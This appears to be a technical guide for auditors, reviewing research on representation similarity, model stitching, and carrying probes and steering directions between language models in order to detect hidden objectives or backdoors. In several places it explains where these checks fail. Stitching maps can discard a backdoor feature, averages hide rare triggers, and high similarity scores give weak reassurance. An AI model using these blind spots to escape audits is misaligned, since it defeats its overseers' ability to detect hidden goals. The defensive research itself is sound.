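Similarity scores can be high for models that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traced this to the models' width and depth, which tend to grow with capability.

Width matters because many dimensions give chance more room. Suppose the activations $A$ and $B$ of two models are independent noise over $N$ inputs, with widths $d_A$ and $d_B$ and variance 1 in every coordinate. Their measured covariance still isn't zero:

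$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\tfrac{1}{N-1}A^\top B\right\|_F^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{N-1}$$

If two models' activations were independent Gaussian noise with $d$ dimensions each, their linear CKA on $N$ inputs would be roughly $d/(N+d)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8, even though the models are unrelated. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem because its chance level, $k/(N-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, doesn't depend on the models' width. With 10 neighbours and the same 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

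Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Two models with 32 and 24 layers, for example, give 768 pairs to choose from.

The remedy is to shuffle. Gröger and colleagues kept one model's activations in order and randomly reordered the other's, so that each picture was matched with the wrong caption. Any remaining similarity is due to chance. After a few hundred shuffles they took the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceeded, and rescaled the observed score $s$:

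$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

After correction, a CKA of 0.6 with a chance threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the auditor has to recompute that maximum for every shuffle, using the same reordering in all layers. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest score inflates the result again. The procedure takes a few seconds for two models on an old graphics card, so an auditor has no good reason to skip it.

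Gröger and colleagues then repeated the picture–caption comparison with 204 pairs of models. After correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no agreement after correction, so the models matched in which inputs they placed close together but not in how close. Comparisons of language models with video models gave the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues proposed the weaker claim that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they named the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

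On this evidence, an auditor should compare neighbours and shouldn't treat a difference in distances as suspicious in itself. Beating the shuffled baseline shows only that two models have something in common, and two language models reading the same English text will almost always beat it. It is more useful to test whether the target differs from a reference by more than two references differ from each other.

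### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues' local measure compared neighbours, while their global measures compared distances or similar quantities, so it was unclear whether the global measures failed because they were global or because they used distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues separated these two explanations. For each model they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This comparison covers the whole dataset without requiring any distances to agree. Over the same number of model pairs, tree overlap also grew with capability after correction for chance, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

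They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the models:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's rescaled lengths, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference reduces the credit to 39%. At this tolerance, the average neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. At $\tau = 0.01$, both kept about 6%, and their growth with capability also weakened. These figures would be consistent with lengths that typically differ by 10–20%. That is a larger difference than it may seem, because most distances in a space with thousands of dimensions are similar anyway.

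In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that these studies conflict mainly because they test for different strengths of agreement. For example, Huh and colleagues' theory predicts that all distances match, but their evidence concerns only whether neighbours match, which is a much weaker requirement. Shi and colleagues also found problems with both of the later studies. Every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap with $k=1$. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with size was established.

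Shi and colleagues object to how Gröger and colleagues search over layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting for chance changed the trend of CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict that drop from the features of single models. When they used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign after correction. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in a space based on derivatives. For an audit, it seems wise to choose the layers before looking at any scores.

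Koepke and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger datasets if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 prompts but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger sample tests much finer distinctions. In several of their tests, overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of prompts. An auditor who wants to find a small cluster of prompts with an odd phrase needs the fine scale, where harmless models also disagree more. The comparison between reference models should therefore use the same prompts and number of neighbours as the comparison with the new model.

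### Similar representations, different reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from captions. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They ran 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems: 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. The main analysis compares the activations of the 14 smaller models at the last token of the prompt.

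The models were more alike on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584), and so did the two largest models. In mathematics, however, the order was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, and in common sense the gap was only 0.007. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model's attention spreads over the whole prompt, which leaves less room for processing specific to that model. Arithmetic may be different because there are few correct ways to do it. Both explanations are tentative.

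These CKA scores are not corrected for chance, which can greatly inflate them when the sample is small. CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved, but with five inputs and thousands of dimensions, noise would also score close to 1, so this score isn't evidence that the models are similar. The main comparison is more reliable because it uses 201 hard and 224 easy problems, so chance should inflate both scores about equally.

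The similarity between two models depends on the difficulty and subject of the prompts, even when neither model has hidden problems. An auditor should therefore compare models on one subject and one level of difficulty at a time. High similarity on problems that neither model can solve provides little reassurance about the new model.

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They measured both values on the prompt, before the models had written anything, so what they call a generation gap is a gap between earlier and later layers. The size of the drop is uncertain because they also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

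Usama and Chang last tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers, and 5.5% in a larger test on the 224 easy problems. They conclude that the shared information plays almost no part in producing answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe barely beat guessing and a signal that tracks whether an answer will be right needn't help choose the answer. Still, the test shows why an auditor can't assume that a concept plays the same role in two models just because a probe finds it in both.

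Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, both in CKA (0.864 compared with 0.612) and in neighbour overlap (0.592 compared with 0.435). This is perhaps the result hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from similar architectures processing the same text, and shuffling the inputs wouldn't remove it. Untrained copies of both models make a useful second baseline. If the trained models are no more alike than the untrained ones, their similarity is poor evidence that they learned the same concepts.

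The choice of layer involves a trade-off. In earlier layers, where models' representations of the prompt mostly match, a mismatch is unusual and deserves attention. In later layers mismatches may be routine, but an auditor can't ignore them, because a hidden objective has to influence the output somewhere. The auditor will have to rely more on steering to find out which ones matter. Usama and Chang's results stop at the end of the prompt. To compare activations during a response, the auditor can feed the same written response to the target and several references, and use the differences among the references as the baseline.

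## Model stitching

Two models can contain the same concept and use it for different things. Model stitching tests whether one model can use the other's activations. The auditor runs the first layers of one model (the sender), then passes the activations through a small trained map and the last layers of another model (the receiver). If this hybrid performs about as well as the receiver alone, the two representations are compatible in at least one sense. Some experiments have found hybrids that work perfectly although the models have almost nothing in common, so a working hybrid is weaker evidence of similar information than researchers had often assumed.

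### The procedure and the penalty

Let $f_{\le i}$ be the sender's first $i$ layers and $g_{>j}$ the receiver's layers after layer $j$. Both models stay frozen, so training changes only the map $s$ between them. The stitching penalty is the loss of the best hybrid minus the loss of the intact receiver $g$:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(g_{>j} \circ s \circ f_{\le i}\big) - L(g)$$

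Here $L$ is usually the error rate on held-out data, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the family of allowed maps, usually affine maps $s(a) = Ma + b$. In a transformer, the same map acts on every token. Such maps can also transfer probes and steering directions between models and help score how exclusive a feature is to one model.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs", after the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) they were built from. The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When its first five layers came from a network trained on photographs of places, the error rose to 65%, a penalty of 22 percentage points. The penalties for three senders were:

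| Layers taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 9 |

The first layers were interchangeable, while later ones were more specific to their task. Without a map between the two models, the error was over 99%, as expected when their coordinates don't correspond.

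The map has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Even an affine map between two layers of width 4,096 has almost 17 million parameters. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, therefore also stitched a network with random weights into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map wasn't learning the task by itself. When they also retrained the receiver's layers, the hybrid could do well even with a random sender.

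### What early stitching experiments found

Bansal and colleagues tested whether good networks all end up with roughly the same internals, which they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and stitched each pair at every layer. Across several convolutional networks and a vision transformer, the penalty never exceeded about 3 points. Training the two networks on separate sets of pictures gave a similar result.

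Changing the training task made little difference. Some networks learned from unlabelled ImageNet pictures and used labels only to train a final linear classifier. Their early layers could replace those of an ordinary classifier with a loss of at most about 5 points of accuracy. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well as the first half of one trained on all ten classes. Even a network trained with half its labels randomised passed this test, although one trained on entirely random labels did not. Better early layers could also improve the network that received them, as when layers trained on 25,000 pictures raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000.

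Similarity scores were less consistent. For one pair of networks, trained with and without labels, linear CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues consider stitching the better tool, partly because a penalty of 3 points has an obvious meaning, unlike a CKA of 0.8. Stitching also ignores useless features. Appending 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can drop them. This is a drawback for auditing, because the map can drop a backdoor's feature just as easily.

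### Three ways to train the map

**Direct matching** makes the mapped activations as close as possible to those the receiver itself produces on the same input:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| s(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \right\|^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression, so it needs no labels or iterative training. The auditor can then measure the distance that remains after the fit and the accuracy of the hybrid model.

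Both measures can be too strict. The leftover distance includes errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore, and the accuracy can suffer because regression shrinks uncertain predictions. Suppose a coordinate in the receiver is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the later layers respond only when it exceeds 0.5. The sender has a noisy copy that agrees with it 70% of the time. The prediction that minimizes squared distance is then +0.4 or −0.4, so the later layers never respond. Multiplying the prediction by 2.5 would produce the right response 70% of the time, but direct matching doesn't do this because it would increase the distance.

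**Task-loss matching** trains the map on the hybrid's final output:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; \ell\big(g_{>j}(s(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)$$

The answer $y$ can be the correct label or the receiver's own output. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) mainly used the receiver's output and found that the two choices gave highly correlated results. Task-loss matching is too weak a test because any activation that leads to the right answer passes, including activations the receiver never produces by itself.

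**Functional latent alignment** is a compromise that Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. The hybrid has to reproduce the receiver's activations at the stitch and at every later layer except the output:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=j}^{k-1} c_l\, \frac{\left\| \hat g_l(x) - g_{\le l}(x) \right\|}{\left\| g_{\le l}(x) \right\|}$$

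Here $k$ is the receiver's number of layers, $\hat g_l(x)$ is the hybrid's activation at receiver layer $l$, and the weights $c_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. An error counts at every layer it reaches, so one that doesn't affect later layers counts only at the stitch. The method should therefore be more lenient than direct matching but stricter than task-loss matching. On image classifiers, its scores were mostly close to those of a map trained on the receiver's own outputs, and generally higher than those of direct matching.

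### A sender that keeps only the label

Suppose a sender sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal, and by layer $i$ it has discarded everything except its answer. Every picture that it classifies as a dog produces exactly the same activation $a_{\text{dog}}$, and likewise for the other nine classes. Let $\mu_c$ be the receiver's average activation for pictures of class $c$. If the sender's ten activations are in general position (none is an affine combination of the others), some affine map satisfies

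$$s(a_c) = \mu_c \quad \text{for all ten classes.}$$

The receiver's last layers then receive $\mu_{\text{dog}}$, the receiver's average representation of dog pictures, whenever the sender predicts "dog". If only a final linear layer remains, the receiver's score for each class at $\mu_{\text{dog}}$ equals its average score for that class over all pictures of dogs. The hybrid therefore predicts "dog" as long as "dog" has the highest average score, which is nearly always true of a good classifier, so the hybrid is right whenever the sender is. If the sender is right 95% of the time and the receiver 93%, the hybrid also reaches 95% and the penalty is −2 points, which makes the sender's representation appear better than the receiver's.

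Yet the sender has kept at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about each picture. It has discarded the breed, the background and any trigger hidden in the picture. The control with a random sender doesn't catch this problem, because the map is in fact too weak to learn the task, and the sender has already solved it.

Direct matching doesn't avoid the problem either if the auditor looks only at accuracy. When the sender provides only the class, the best prediction of the receiver's activation is the class average, so direct matching finds the same map. Only the leftover distance shows that something is missing, because it measures how much the receiver's activations vary within each class. This distance can still be small. In the earlier example of the missing flag, where model A represents a topic and a codeword and model B only the topic, stitching B into A leaves 4/404 (about 1%) of A's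 variance unexplained. A hybrid that only has to name the topic loses no accuracy.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves a related result for the case where both models end in a linear layer. If the auditor stitches just before that layer with a linear map, the hybrid's error equals that of the sender's best linear classifier. The receiver makes no difference, so a stitch there measures only how good the sender is.

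They also show that close activations do guarantee a good hybrid. Let $E$ be the mean squared distance left over from direct matching, let $R_g$ be the receiver's own mean squared error, and suppose that the receiver's later layers stretch distances by at most a factor $\kappa$. Their bound on the hybrid's error can be written as

$$\sqrt{R_{\text{hybrid}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_g} + \kappa\sqrt{E}$$

With $R_g = 0.04$, $E = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the hybrid's error is at most $(0.2 + 0.1)^2 = 0.09$. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound is 1.44, which is probably useless, and $\kappa$ can be large because a deep stack of layers can stretch some distances a great deal. A hybrid can also perform well when the activations are not close.

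The more detailed the task, the more information a sender must keep to pass a stitching test. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that if two representations are fully interchangeable for a detailed task, they are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it. In a test with 100 image classes grouped into 20 broader ones, similarity on the 20 classes was almost always at least as high as on the 100. A sender that kept only the broad class would pass the coarse test but fail the detailed one. Predicting the next token is far more detailed than either task, because a language model has to choose among many thousands of tokens at every position. Its late layers must therefore keep far more information than those of the animal classifier, but stitching still checks only for information that the predictions in the sample require.

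### Hybrids that should not work

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers with 10 to 18 layers and stitched every ordered pair, including layers at different depths. A layer from the sending network could replace almost any layer in the receiving network that came earlier in proportion to the network's length. They had expected each layer to be compatible with only one or two layers at a similar depth. Even representations from near the sending network's output worked in place of those near the receiving network's input.

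They suggested two explanations. The sender may have kept all the information that matters, which may be only the class if networks gradually discard everything else. Alternatively, the map may be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test this, they compared the mapped activations with those the receiver normally receives. The distances were usually larger after task-loss matching than after direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

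Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence of hacking. They first ran a sanity check that any sensible method ought to pass: for each layer, find the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. They then repeated the search in a network trained from another seed, where the right answer is the layer at the same position. The methods found the right layer this often:

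| Method | Convolutional, same network | Transformer, same network | Convolutional, other seed | Transformer, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

(Guessing would give 12.5% for the convolutional networks and 8.3% for the transformers.)

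Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched a layer to itself, they started training from the perfect map, which changes nothing. Training still moved away from that map because another one made the network's answers slightly better.

They also trained a separate detector for each receiver layer to tell ordinary activations from abnormal ones. After task-loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the mapped activations from the receiver's own, often perfectly, even though the hybrids were highly accurate. With direct matching, the mapped activations looked abnormal only when the hybrids had low accuracy. An auditor who uses task-loss matching should run a similar check on the mapped activations.

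Balogh and Jelasity also ran sensitivity and specificity tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues. The accuracy of directly matched hybrids had rank correlations of at least 0.86 with differences in probe accuracy across two architectures and three image datasets. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had found reliable, was inconsistent on the specificity tests, where one correlation was 0.99 and another was not statistically significant.

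In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases in which they knew what each model had learned. They trained the receiver on handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, so only the shape was useful. They trained the sender on plain coloured squares. Then they stitched the two models together using pictures in which each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour gave the answer. The stitched model was more accurate than the receiver alone.

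The sender might have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers removed the digits from the test as well. They stitched the colour model into a classifier of grey digits. To train and test the map, they used only plain coloured squares, with each colour standing for a digit. The classifier alone scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on the squares at every layer.

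Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with random clusters. They picked a random vector for each class, added noise around it, and fed the results through a map into an ImageNet classifier that scores 76% on real pictures. Accuracy was below 5% when the clusters entered before the first or second block of layers, 97% before the third, and 100% from the fourth on. The clusters are very nearly equivalent to the sender that keeps only the label. The failures at the first two blocks suggest that high accuracy is harder to reach when the receiver still has most of its processing to do, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have fixed them.

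Another hybrid joined an ImageNet classifier, without its final layer, to the final layer of a birdsong classifier. It sorted ten kinds of ImageNet picture with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong model's 78% on birdsong. Stitches nearer the input did much worse, and the earliest reached only 15%. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map to treat every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. This also worked, especially at later layers. Under the usual interpretation of a low penalty, this result would mean that the network's representations of 7s contain the same information as its representations of 8s.

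A defender of stitching could fairly object that in the experiments with noise, birdsong and shifted digits, the map was trained on a different task from the receiver's, which Bansal and colleagues never did. The experiment in which colour and shape both gave the answer is harder to dismiss, because it follows the standard procedure. Smith and colleagues propose that hybrids work when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. When they blurred the random clusters, accuracy fell.

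### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that the problem also affects methods other than task-loss matching. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, and a receiver on the ordinary pictures. The sender relied on the pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance without it. Direct matching, functional latent alignment and both kinds of task-loss matching all gave high similarity scores in the deep layers.

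Their remedy trains the map on new pictures that the sender represents almost identically to the training pictures. For each training picture $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation is almost the same as for $x$. If the sender responds only to the pixel, the new picture $x'$ can have the right pixel and nonsense everywhere else. The training target is the receiver's own response to $x'$. The correct labels can't be the target, because then the receiver's response to $x'$ would play no part in the training. If both models rely on the same things, the receiver responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the map also works on normal pictures. Otherwise the map learns to reproduce the receiver's response to nonsense and fails on normal pictures. With this change, the similarity of the pixel-based sender quickly fell to chance.

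This looks like the best available repair, but it has drawbacks for an auditor. Harmless models also lose similarity under the stricter test, since ordinary networks tend to differ in what they ignore. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs matched one another better than ordinary networks did. The experiments also used only image classifiers. Suitable inputs would probably be harder to find for a language model, because text is made of discrete tokens that can't be changed gradually as pixels can.

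### Using stitching in an audit

The auditor's choice of sender affects whether stitching can reveal a hidden feature in the target. If the target is the sender and a reference model is the receiver, the map can discard whatever the reference doesn't need, so a hidden feature in the target doesn't raise the stitching loss. If the reference is the sender, its activations have to supply everything that the target's last layers use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* supports using the reference as sender by proving that the stitching loss measures task information that the receiver's representation has and the sender's lacks. The paper's 12,459 comparisons of layers in image classifiers often showed large differences between the two directions. Its similarity score therefore uses the lower of the two results, but someone looking for hidden behaviour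 should look at the two results separately.

Auditors should also compare the hybrid's outputs with the target's own, because the correct answers contain no misbehaviour. If the target has a backdoor that the hybrid has lost, the hybrid scores better on correct answers and the penalty is negative. An average hides rare triggers here too, so it makes more sense to rank prompts by how much the hybrid's output differs from the target's and read the ones that differ most.

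A low penalty shows that an affine map can extract enough from the sender's activations to do the task on the prompts tested. It is therefore poor evidence that the target has no hidden objective. A low penalty is more informative if the map came from direct matching with a small leftover distance, and if the stitch is early enough that the receiver must still do substantial computation.

A high penalty is potentially more informative than a low one. Because task-loss matching is so lenient, Balogh and Jelasity consider it suitable for showing that two representations are incompatible. But the penalty may also be high because the training missed a good map or because the sender is worse at the task. Smith and colleagues suspect that a weaker sender explains one of their failures, in which a network trained on artificially restyled pictures reached at most 49% when stitched into the ImageNet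 classifier. An auditor can check the sender's own performance, restart the training from the direct-matching solution, and stitch two reference models together to see what penalty is normal. If the target's penalty is still unusually high, the auditor then needs to find out which features are responsible, because the penalty is only a single number.

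## Moving probes and steering directions from one model to another

An auditor concerned about one concept can run a more targeted test than stitching. Suppose researchers have trained a probe for deception in a reference model and checked that it works there. The auditor fits a linear map between the reference and the target on ordinary text, which needn't contain any deception, and uses it to convert the probe. If the converted probe also separates honest from deceptive text in the target, the target encodes the distinction in a corresponding way. The auditor can also convert a steering direction and check whether it changes the target's output as it changed the reference's. In experiments so far, probes have mostly kept working after conversion, while steering directions have been less reliable.

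If the labelled texts used to train a probe are available, training a new probe on the target takes little compute and is usually preferable, as Alpman and Altun (2026) point out in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* Converting the existing probe is useful when those texts are private or lost. It also tests whether the two models encode the concept along corresponding directions, because a converted probe should work only if they do. A new probe can't test this, since it may rely on any pattern in the target that separates the examples.

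### Two conversion rules

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that probes and steering directions need different conversions. The auditor fits two maps by regression, one in each direction:

$$a_{\text{tar}} \approx F a_{\text{ref}} + b, \qquad a_{\text{ref}} \approx G a_{\text{tar}} + c$$

A steering direction $\delta$ is a displacement. If the reference's activation moves by $\delta$, the matching activation in the target moves by

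$$F(a_{\text{ref}} + \delta) + b - (F a_{\text{ref}} + b) = F\delta$$

so a steering direction goes through the forward map. A probe $w$ instead computes a score from an activation. To get the same score from the target's activation, the auditor substitutes the reverse map:

$$w \cdot a_{\text{ref}} \approx w \cdot (G a_{\text{tar}} + c) = (G^\top w) \cdot a_{\text{tar}} + w \cdot c$$

To move a probe, the auditor therefore multiplies its weight vector $w$ by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $w \cdot c$ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of texts, but the auditor may need a new threshold. Alpman and Altun recommend setting the threshold on harmless text of the kind the probe will monitor, because thresholds set on other text caused extra false alarms.

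For example, suppose the target stores the first of two coordinates at twice the reference's scale and the second at half:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$ for steering and $(0.5, 2)$ for probing. Two texts with reference activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both score 4 on the original probe. Their activations in the target model are $(6, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1.5)$. The correctly converted probe still gives 4 for both, while using the steering direction as a probe gives 12.25 and 4.75.

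The two rules agree if the map is a rotation $Q$, because the reverse map is then $Q^\top$, and transposing that gives $Q$. There is some reason to expect the map to be close to a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next block uses it. A network can rotate its activations and undo the rotation later, but it can't do the same with an uneven stretch, because the rescaling would change the result. The rescaling therefore fixes the angles within each model, although two models could still have different angles.

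The paper tested this with directions that each make a model more likely to output one word. It fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words between models from different families. A direction for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so the paper compared each transferred direction's effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own direction. Over 56 ordered pairs of models, the rank correlation at middle layers was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best unrestricted linear map, so the rotation captured most of what a linear map could.

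### Probes and steering between model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested their rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral passages from Wikipedia, then carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs, which gave twelve cases. They measured probes by AUROC. If someone draws one text with the concept and one without, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the first text the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of performance a carried probe keeps is

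$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{carried}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

For steering, the corresponding ratio is the effect of the transferred direction divided by the effect of the target model's own direction. Steering more strongly increases the effect but also disturbs more unrelated behaviour, so the comparison used strengths at which both directions changed next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

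Carried probes kept 81–91% of the target's own performance in all twelve cases. Carried steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probe in eleven cases. Using the wrong rule could ruin either one, especially when Gemma was involved:

| Concept and models | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, steering rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
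| Truthfulness, LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA to Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The advantage of probes over steering is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The target's own probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, and near that ceiling a probe can lose a lot of separation between the classes while its AUROC barely falls. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation directly, carried probes kept 65–79% of it and beat steering in nine of the twelve cases, but results were inconclusive in nine of the twelve by the thresholds they had set in advance. The cases also share three models, so they aren't independent. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47%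 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

A direction carried over from another model can steer the target model without resembling the target's own direction. The two sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.02 and −0.17 with Gemma's own sentiment direction, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. An auditor should therefore judge a carried direction by its effect, not by its angle to the target's own.

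### Which direction to carry

The best probe for a concept and the best steering direction for it are usually different, even within one model. Let $\Delta$ be the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of activations within each class. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta$$

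When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference $\Delta$. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. Probing worked best at fairly small $\lambda$, while steering worked best closer to the mean difference. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness still worked for steering, even though it was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

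So an auditor should transfer the mean difference for steering. The choice of probe is less clear, because Alpman and Altun found that the mean difference was also the best probe to transfer. They tested six models from four families and fitted a rotation on only 600 neutral sentences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, going all the way from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference lowered the AUROC in the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it slightly in the new one, from 0.81 to 0.82. They attribute this to the covariance adjustment amplifying directions with little variance, which don't transfer well. Gemma-3-12B's mean difference was very poor, which suggests that this advice won't suit every model. Transferring both versions is easy, since each is a single vector.

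Ridge regression and neural networks matched the activations on neutral sentences better than the rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but the probes they transferred did worse. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps shrinking some directions much more than others. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, a rotation transferred probes about as well as regression in ten of the twelve cases and worse in the other two. A rotation is a sensible default for probes, but low error on neutral text is weak evidence that a map will transfer the concept.

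### Properties of the text and properties of the model

When the label described the prompt, the probes Alpman and Altun carried over from another model did about as well as probes trained on the target. In separating unsafe prompts from safe ones, the carried probes had an AUROC of 0.97 on one dataset and 0.98 on another, compared with 0.98 on both for probes trained on the target. They did worse on sycophancy, where the label recorded whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user. There, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic-regression probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes.

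Part of the reason is that the models gave in on different prompts. On one subset, their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and this disagreement explained almost all of the mean difference's loss. A probe that predicts when the reference model gives in may transfer accurately and still be wrong about when the target does. Over all 300 prompts, though, 69% of the loss came from the direction itself.

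This matters for auditors because a hidden objective is a property of the model, not of the prompt. Probes for behavioural labels sometimes transfer better. Sadeghi and Becker's probes for whether a model could answer a factual question kept 89–96% of their performance when moved to another model. The models in that study also agreed more on which questions they could answer, at 0.56–0.65 on the same scale.

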